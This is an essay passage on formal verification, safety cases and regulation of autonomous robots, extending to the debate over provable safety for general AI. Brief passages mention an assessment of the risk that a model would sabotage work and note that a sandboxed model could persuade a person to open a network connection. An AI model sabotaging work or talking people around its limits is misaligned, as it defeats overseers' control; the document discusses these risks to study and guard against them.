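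The next step is to get from a formal requirement to a verification result. FRET can generate contracts to attach to a design in Simulink, a widely used program for drawing control systems as block diagrams. Farrell and colleagues found this difficult for the engine controller, apparently because their industrial partner's model was so large. The method ends with a verification report, which is the document a regulator would read. Luckcuck and colleagues describe the early steps carefully but say little about the report and leave its form to the developer.

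### What regulators need

Regulation is often the first obstacle to formal evidence. Luckcuck and Farrell (2020), in *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems*, point out that cars and aircraft have clear rules for human drivers and pilots, some of which researchers have formalised and used to check autonomous systems. Nuclear and space robots do such varied jobs that their regulation relies more on general principles. These principles leave room for new kinds of robot but are hard to formalise, so the developer has to write specific requirements and then argue, in prose, that a robot which meets them also satisfies the principle.

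Luckcuck and Farrell describe two workshops with nuclear operators, robot developers and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which at the time had no guidance specific to autonomous systems. In the second workshop, participants examined two laser-cutting robots and two for remote handling or maintenance, and asked what would change if the robots became autonomous. They noted that a safety assessment might have to cover transporting and cleaning the robot as well as its work, and that a person could have to go back into the hazardous area if the robot broke down. Both workshops showed that the industry had no standard good practice for building autonomous systems that can be rigorously verified.

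In February 2019, 29 people from universities and industry met at the space workshop to discuss cyber security. Participants said the industry was accepting more risk for more profit. Other organisations could disregard the European Space Agency's launch rules, and often did, and some companies had not seriously considered security. Better proofs would not help much there, because companies that can launch without evidence have little reason to pay for it.

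After the nuclear workshops, Luckcuck and Farrell said they were drafting guidelines with the regulator. RAIN's *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021) appears to be the result, although Farrell is not among its six authors. *Principles* recommends the strongest verification for the most critical components, so that developers can prove properties of a robot's decision-making without proving everything. It also recommends that an unpredictable component, such as a machine-learning classifier, act only through a simpler "governor" that engineers can analyse. It describes traceable requirements as crucial for any organisation that must justify using such a robot.

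Civil aviation already has a formal route for this kind of evidence. Manufacturers usually seek approval for airborne software under the standard DO-178C, which lists what they must verify. Its supplement DO-333, published in 2011, lets them meet some of those objectives with formal analysis instead of tests or reviews. They must justify the method's soundness, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and they must still run some tests on the target hardware. So regulators do accept proofs in some cases. But DO-333 covers whether software meets its requirements, so it would not have helped the dressing team decide whether 0.9 was high enough.

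### Standards and their use

Farrell has also worked on standards. Her web page lists her as secretary of the working group for IEEE 7009, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) on how autonomous systems should fail safely. She was first author of *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), which described the draft with one example from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated sector. IEEE authorised the project in June 2017, published the standard in July 2024 and lists it as active (IEEE, 2024). In November 2024 it authorised a follow-on project, P7009.1, on how to intervene when a system behaves abnormally.

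The standard's "active" status means that it is current, but doesn't mean that any regulator requires it. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) describe standards as documents that guide people in proving compliance with regulations, and note that regulators never use many of the vast number that exist. They also considered it impossible at the time to turn a written standard into formal specifications that a tool could check.

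Farrell's colleagues at Manchester have since asked regulators what evidence they expect. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), which Farrell did not co-author, reports on a September 2024 workshop with six British bodies responsible for workplace safety, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation. The regulators wanted a safety case from the early stages of design, with explicit assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. They also wanted evidence that the safety system is independent of the AI and that a human operator can intervene. The report's summary of suitable methods mentions simulation, physical tests and real-world experiments, but not formal proof. Proof could still help meet several of these demands, such as showing that the safety system is independent, but the regulators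 asked for much more than proof.

Such a safety case also has to stay up to date, and people now do most of that work by hand. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, again without Farrell, wrote a program that regenerates part of the argument whenever a verification result changes (*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, 2025). Their example is a nuclear inspection robot that slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a second. The program handles results from PRISM, a model checker for probabilities, but engineers must still link results from the other model checker they used by hand. So far, the team has only proposed updating the argument while the robot is working.

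In the 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues estimate roughly how long the missing pieces will take to develop. They expect templates for assurance evidence, shared terminology and benchmark case studies within 10 years, reusable patterns for assurance cases and tools that work together in 10 to 20 years, and broad regulatory acceptance in 20 years or more.

These dates are closer to a research agenda than a forecast. The participants came from universities, research institutes and industry, and the report lists no regulator among them. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, so regulators can approve particular systems long before they accept autonomous systems in general. A slow timetable is more plausible for nuclear robots, which cannot build up a comparable operating record. Evidence templates don't seem to need ten years, since regulators have already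 described much of what they want.

### A persuasive argument can be wrong

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, published a well-known criticism of safety cases in 2011. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

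The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case drawn up in the preceding years had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Traceability would not have corrected this, because every hazard on a list can be traced to a claim even if the list omits a critical hazard.

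Advocates of formal methods can reply that formalisation exposes errors that are hard to see in prose. The dressing study gives this reply some support. An expert had reviewed all 146 requirements before formalisation, and two experts had checked the formal versions, yet the contradiction about spoken commands remained until Kind2 found it. A model checker is also a good remedy for the bias Leveson describes, because it searches for failures whether or not they would hurt the robot's chances of approval.

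However, Kind2 checked only for contradictions. It could not flag a requirement for letting the robot miss one potential collision in ten or wait 30 seconds for corrective action, because neither figure is contradictory. The expert who supplied these figures also checked the requirements that contain them, so the check was not independent. The team did not count the points they had to clarify or the changes that followed, and nobody gave the English requirements to a second group of reviewers for comparison. The study therefore cannot show how many errors formalisation caught that another careful reading would have missed.

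Formalisation would not have found a missing hazard either. The earlier hazard analyses were better suited to that, because the analysts looked for ways in which the robot or its user could go wrong, much as Leveson recommends. Formal requirements are easier for an outsider to criticise, though. A regulator can dispute a figure of 0.9 more precisely than "a high level of accuracy", provided that the assurance case records whose judgement the figure was.

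## Learned components and the wider dispute over provable AI safety

A robot may be required to detect 90% of potential collisions, and on many modern robots a neural network does the detecting. Engineers can specify a correct plan exactly, for example as a list of cells that contain no obstacles. But a network that detects pedestrians takes a grid of pixel values as input, and nobody has a formula that could replace the network by identifying exactly which grids show a pedestrian.

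Engineers therefore define correctness by example, using labelled images, and any accuracy figure depends on which images they chose. In the 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees these images represent the world. People carrying umbrellas may be rare in the training data, and new kinds of road furniture appear after training ends. The report also describes a car that detects a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus and classifies it as a pedestrian crossing the road. The network has, in a sense, detected a person correctly, and the error is in how the car's system interprets that detection. So even a good result about the network would not show that the car is safe, and the participants regard how to get from one to the other as an open problem.

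An error rate also doesn't show whether errors occur in succession or how serious they are. Suppose a vision system processes 10 frames a second and is wrong in 0.1% of them. It processes 36,000 frames an hour and makes 36 errors on average. If the errors are independent, and the car loses track of a pedestrian only after three wrong frames in a row, this happens about 36,000 × 0.001³ = 0.000036 times an hour, or once in 28,000 hours. But if low sun causes all 36 errors in a row, the car misses the pedestrian for 3.6 seconds, in which it travels 48 metres at 30 miles an hour. The workshop report also notes that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign is much less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign.

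### Containing the network

Farrell and her co-authors mostly respond by limiting what depends on the network. In *Developing Multi-Agent Systems with Degrees of Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, a short position paper, Dennis, Farrell and Fisher (2023) propose that designers choose a neural or a symbolic component for each task according to the speed, transparency and accuracy it needs. In a driverless car, a network would probably recognise objects, while a symbolic agent would make the high-level decisions a driver used to make. Engineers can check such an agent against the rules of the road, and it can explain its choices. Runtime monitors would check whether both kinds of component meet their requirements.

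According to the paper, a symbolic agent may be too slow to avoid an obstacle in an emergency, so a neural component might take over when time is short. This is sensible engineering, but it gives the most urgent decisions to the component that is hardest to verify.

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, likewise recommends using learning only for functions it suits and designing the system so that a network's failures do not spread. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) describes a later version of this idea, in which a symbolic planner between perception and movement checks each plan against safety constraints before the robot carries it out.

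The planner still needs a measure of how reliable the network's output is. The workshop report recommends giving each learned component a contract that states its assumptions, operating range and confidence. Engineers can work backwards from the rest of the system to determine how accurate perception must be for the robot to stay safe. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) call this technique a perception contract in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. It gives testers a target, but a network that meets the target in one environment may miss it in another. The paper therefore uses data from the new environment to estimate the chance that the old model still covers it. The result includes both a probability of safety and a level of confidence in it, for instance 95% confidence that the robot has at least a 99% probability of completing its task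 safely.

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added an independent safety layer to a small wheeled robot that inspects nuclear stores. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software for connecting a robot's programs. One set of programs drives the robot, while a separate safety agent reads a laser scanner and requests a stop if anything comes within 5 centimetres. An intermediate program passes on the driving commands, but replaces them with a speed of zero when the agent requests a stop. The team model-checked the agent and used Dafny to verify a model of the intermediate program. In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time they moved an obstacle into its way.

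This design does not need a definition of a pedestrian, because the agent only compares a distance with a threshold. As a result, the agent cannot treat a person differently from a barrel. The proof holds even if the driving software is unreliable. The prototype used conventional navigation software, although the same layer could supervise a neural network.

The proof also covers less than the requirement, which told the robot to stop "immediately". The model checker could not express deadlines, so the team proved

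G(too_close → F stopped)

where F means "eventually". At half a metre per second, a robot covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so this formula allows a collision. Both terms are also beliefs of the agent, which records that the robot has stopped once it has issued the command. The proof would hold even if the wheels kept turning. In addition, the agent and the driving software shared a scanner and a computer, so a single fault could disable both. The authors plan to separate them, and acknowledge that stopping near a hazard may be unsafe and that they have no guarantee for the whole system.

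In simulation the agent intervened so often that the team had to change the route planner's settings to keep the robot away from unsafe areas. A stricter layer would intervene even more. The workshop report acknowledges that badly chosen constraints may produce a system that is "safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous". Frequent stops are probably acceptable for an inspection robot. The participants' suggestion of keeping AI out of safety-critical parts is much harder to apply to a driverless car that relies on learned vision to detect pedestrians, and the fleets with good safety records went into service without waiting for a proof about their vision systems.

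### What verifiers can prove about a network

Research on verifying networks directly has advanced a long way, mostly on narrower properties. The most common is local robustness. If the network labels an image x₀ correctly, it must give the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most a small amount ε. This property does not require a definition of "pedestrian", but it covers only images almost identical to one that somebody has already labelled.

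Many verifiers calculate bounds on each neuron. A simple example is a network with one input a, between 0 and 1, and two neurons that both compute max(0, a). The output is the first neuron minus the second, so it is always 0. A verifier that tracks only ranges calculates that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so it can only bound the output between −1 and 1. This is too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.6. If the verifier splits the input range in half, it can bound the output between −0.5 and 0.5 in each half, and the proof succeeds. Real tools use tighter bounds and choose their splits carefully, but the number of cases can still double with every round of splitting.

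An annual competition compares these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 problems, on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

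The largest network classifies images. A real safety property is easier to state for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters each, because their five inputs are physical quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft. Ladner and his co-authors still call neural network verification an open problem.

Their rules also show why a regulator should ask for more than a tool's verdict. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, but the organisers generally don't know the correct answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it. A false claim of proof may therefore go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on a computer that rounds. The organisers tightened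 the rules on counterexamples in 2026, but concede that some borderline cases still depend on how the computer runs the network.

### From the network to the whole system

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) verified a complete control loop without analysing the inside of its neural network. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network, uses a camera image to estimate how far an aircraft is from the taxiway centreline and which way it is pointing. The team used labelled images to count how often TaxiNet gave each estimate for each true position, treated these frequencies as probabilities, and combined them with models of the steering and the aircraft's movement. They then used the model checker PRISM to calculate the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline.

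TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The team then analysed 40 time steps, assuming at least a 90% chance that the aircraft started on the centreline and pointed straight ahead. The worst-case probability of straying was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. Pooling the images gave 0.307, which overstates the risk on a bright taxiway about tenfold and greatly understates it on a dark one.

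These figures depend on the assumptions that engineers have identified the relevant lighting conditions, that the images represent each condition, and that a grid of positions is detailed enough. The model also draws a new error at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the aircraft's state and the lighting. A smear on the lens that causes the same mistake in 40 successive frames would break this assumption, as low sun did in the pedestrian example. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) identify limited data and the division of continuous positions into cells as two more sources of error in such models. They replace single probabilities with ranges to allow for both.

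Even a guarantee that covers only a few seconds can take a long time to verify. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) showed with 95% confidence that a one-tenth-scale racing car stays more than 20 centimetres from the walls for five seconds (50 time steps). The verification assumed that the car's tyres never slip and took over 150 hours.

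### Guaranteed safe AI, its critics and safety cases

Researchers who work on general-purpose AI systems disagree about similar limits. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that these systems need quantitative safety guarantees, such as a limit on the probability of a particular harm. The guarantees would come from three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

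Dalrymple and his colleagues consider tests alone too weak for very capable systems, because tests cover only some of the situations such a system will meet. They want a world model that represents its own uncertainty, though they don't expect it to be perfect, and they think AI could help people write it. Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, built around a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI's proposed actions. This design resembles Safe-ROS, but its specification is far more ambitious.

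Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), on the forum LessWrong. He accepts that formal verification works for software, but argues that proofs are about symbols and cannot establish anything certain about physical things. In his view, the strongest possible guarantee would cover only a rough approximation of the world over a short period. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything harmful, for example, would require predicting what any sequence would do in a human body. He also doubts that advances in AI will remove these limits soon.

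Meanwhile, developers and regulators must make decisions about existing systems, and they rely mainly on empirical evidence. The University of York's AMLAS method (2021) explains how to build a safety case for a learned component from its requirements, data and test results. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument for frontier AI, the most capable general models. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Anthropic published a pilot report of this general kind in 2025 on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage work, and another on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Both reports rely on tests, monitoring and judgement, and neither contains a proof of safety.

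Farrell's research concerns robots and aerospace software. According to the report of a workshop she co-organised, participants thought the energy use of large language models could worsen the climate crisis and feared that AI in general could cause mass unemployment. Neither concern is about whether anyone could prove a general AI system safe. The table therefore compares her approach for robots with proposals for a different kind of system.

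| Position | Can the property be specified? | Can the environment be modelled? | Does the system split into checkable parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneous verification of robots | Yes for decisions, only partly for perception | Partly, with monitors to check assumptions | Yes, if designers plan for it |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Yes, with a lot of work | Well enough, if the model includes its uncertainty | A verifier can work separately from the AI |
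| Dickson | Yes for software, rarely for physical harm | Only roughly and for short periods | Software does, but its physical effects don't |
| Frontier safety cases | Through test thresholds and judgement | Tests and monitoring replace a full model | Into claims more than components |

All these positions work better for narrow properties. "Stay 5 centimetres away" can be written as a formula, but formalising "cause no serious harm" would require a theory of harm. A safety case avoids the need for that theory by relying on, for instance, a model's result on a test of dangerous knowledge. But somebody still has to judge whether the test measures the danger, much as somebody had to judge whether 0.9 was high enough for the dressing robot.

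Dickson has the stronger argument about modelling the environment where guarantees are concerned. TaxiNet's 40 steps and the racing car's five seconds are close to what he said to expect. Rough models are still useful for finding faults. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced 32 of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. A rough model can expose a fault if it includes the conditions that cause that fault, but a guarantee needs a model that includes everything that could cause harm, which is more realistic for a taxiway than for the human body.

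Robots and frontier AI differ most in how they divide into parts. A robot's designers can put vision, planning and movement in separate programs. A large language model interprets a request, plans an answer and writes it within one network, so there is no obvious place for a contract between these steps. Developers can create a boundary outside the model by limiting which files it can open or which commands it can run, and formal methods suit such limits well. Engineers could prove that a program without permission can never open a network connection, but the model could still persuade a person to open one.

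### What AI-written proofs change

The labour of writing proofs used to be a strong practical objection to all of these plans. The original proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification took roughly 20 person-years. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments. The verifier, one of the three components that Dalrymple and his co-authors call for, has therefore become much easier to supply. Such agents may well be able to solve the debris-grasping problem that no team solved at VerifyThis 2022.

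Nobody has to trust the agents, because a separate program checks every step of the proof. The network competition requires no similar check, so people still have to trust the verifiers, including the one an AI wrote.

A checked proof doesn't show that the specification was right. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the classification theorem for decades, so Axiom's agents had a fixed target. A team building a robot usually has to write a new specification. An AI agent could prove the Safe-ROS formula almost instantly, but the formula would still allow the robot to stop after hitting the wall.

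Proofs that take little effort can help people find such mistakes, because engineers can check more of what follows from a specification. Someone might ask whether the dressing robot's requirements ever allow it to move while it has lost track of the user, and a counterexample would reveal the unintended restart. A person who knows the robot must then decide whether that behaviour is acceptable. The workshop report places certified systems that combine symbolic and learned components at least 20 years away. Easier proofs could bring that date forward, but engineers would still need a definition of a pedestrian and data from streets that nobody has recorded.
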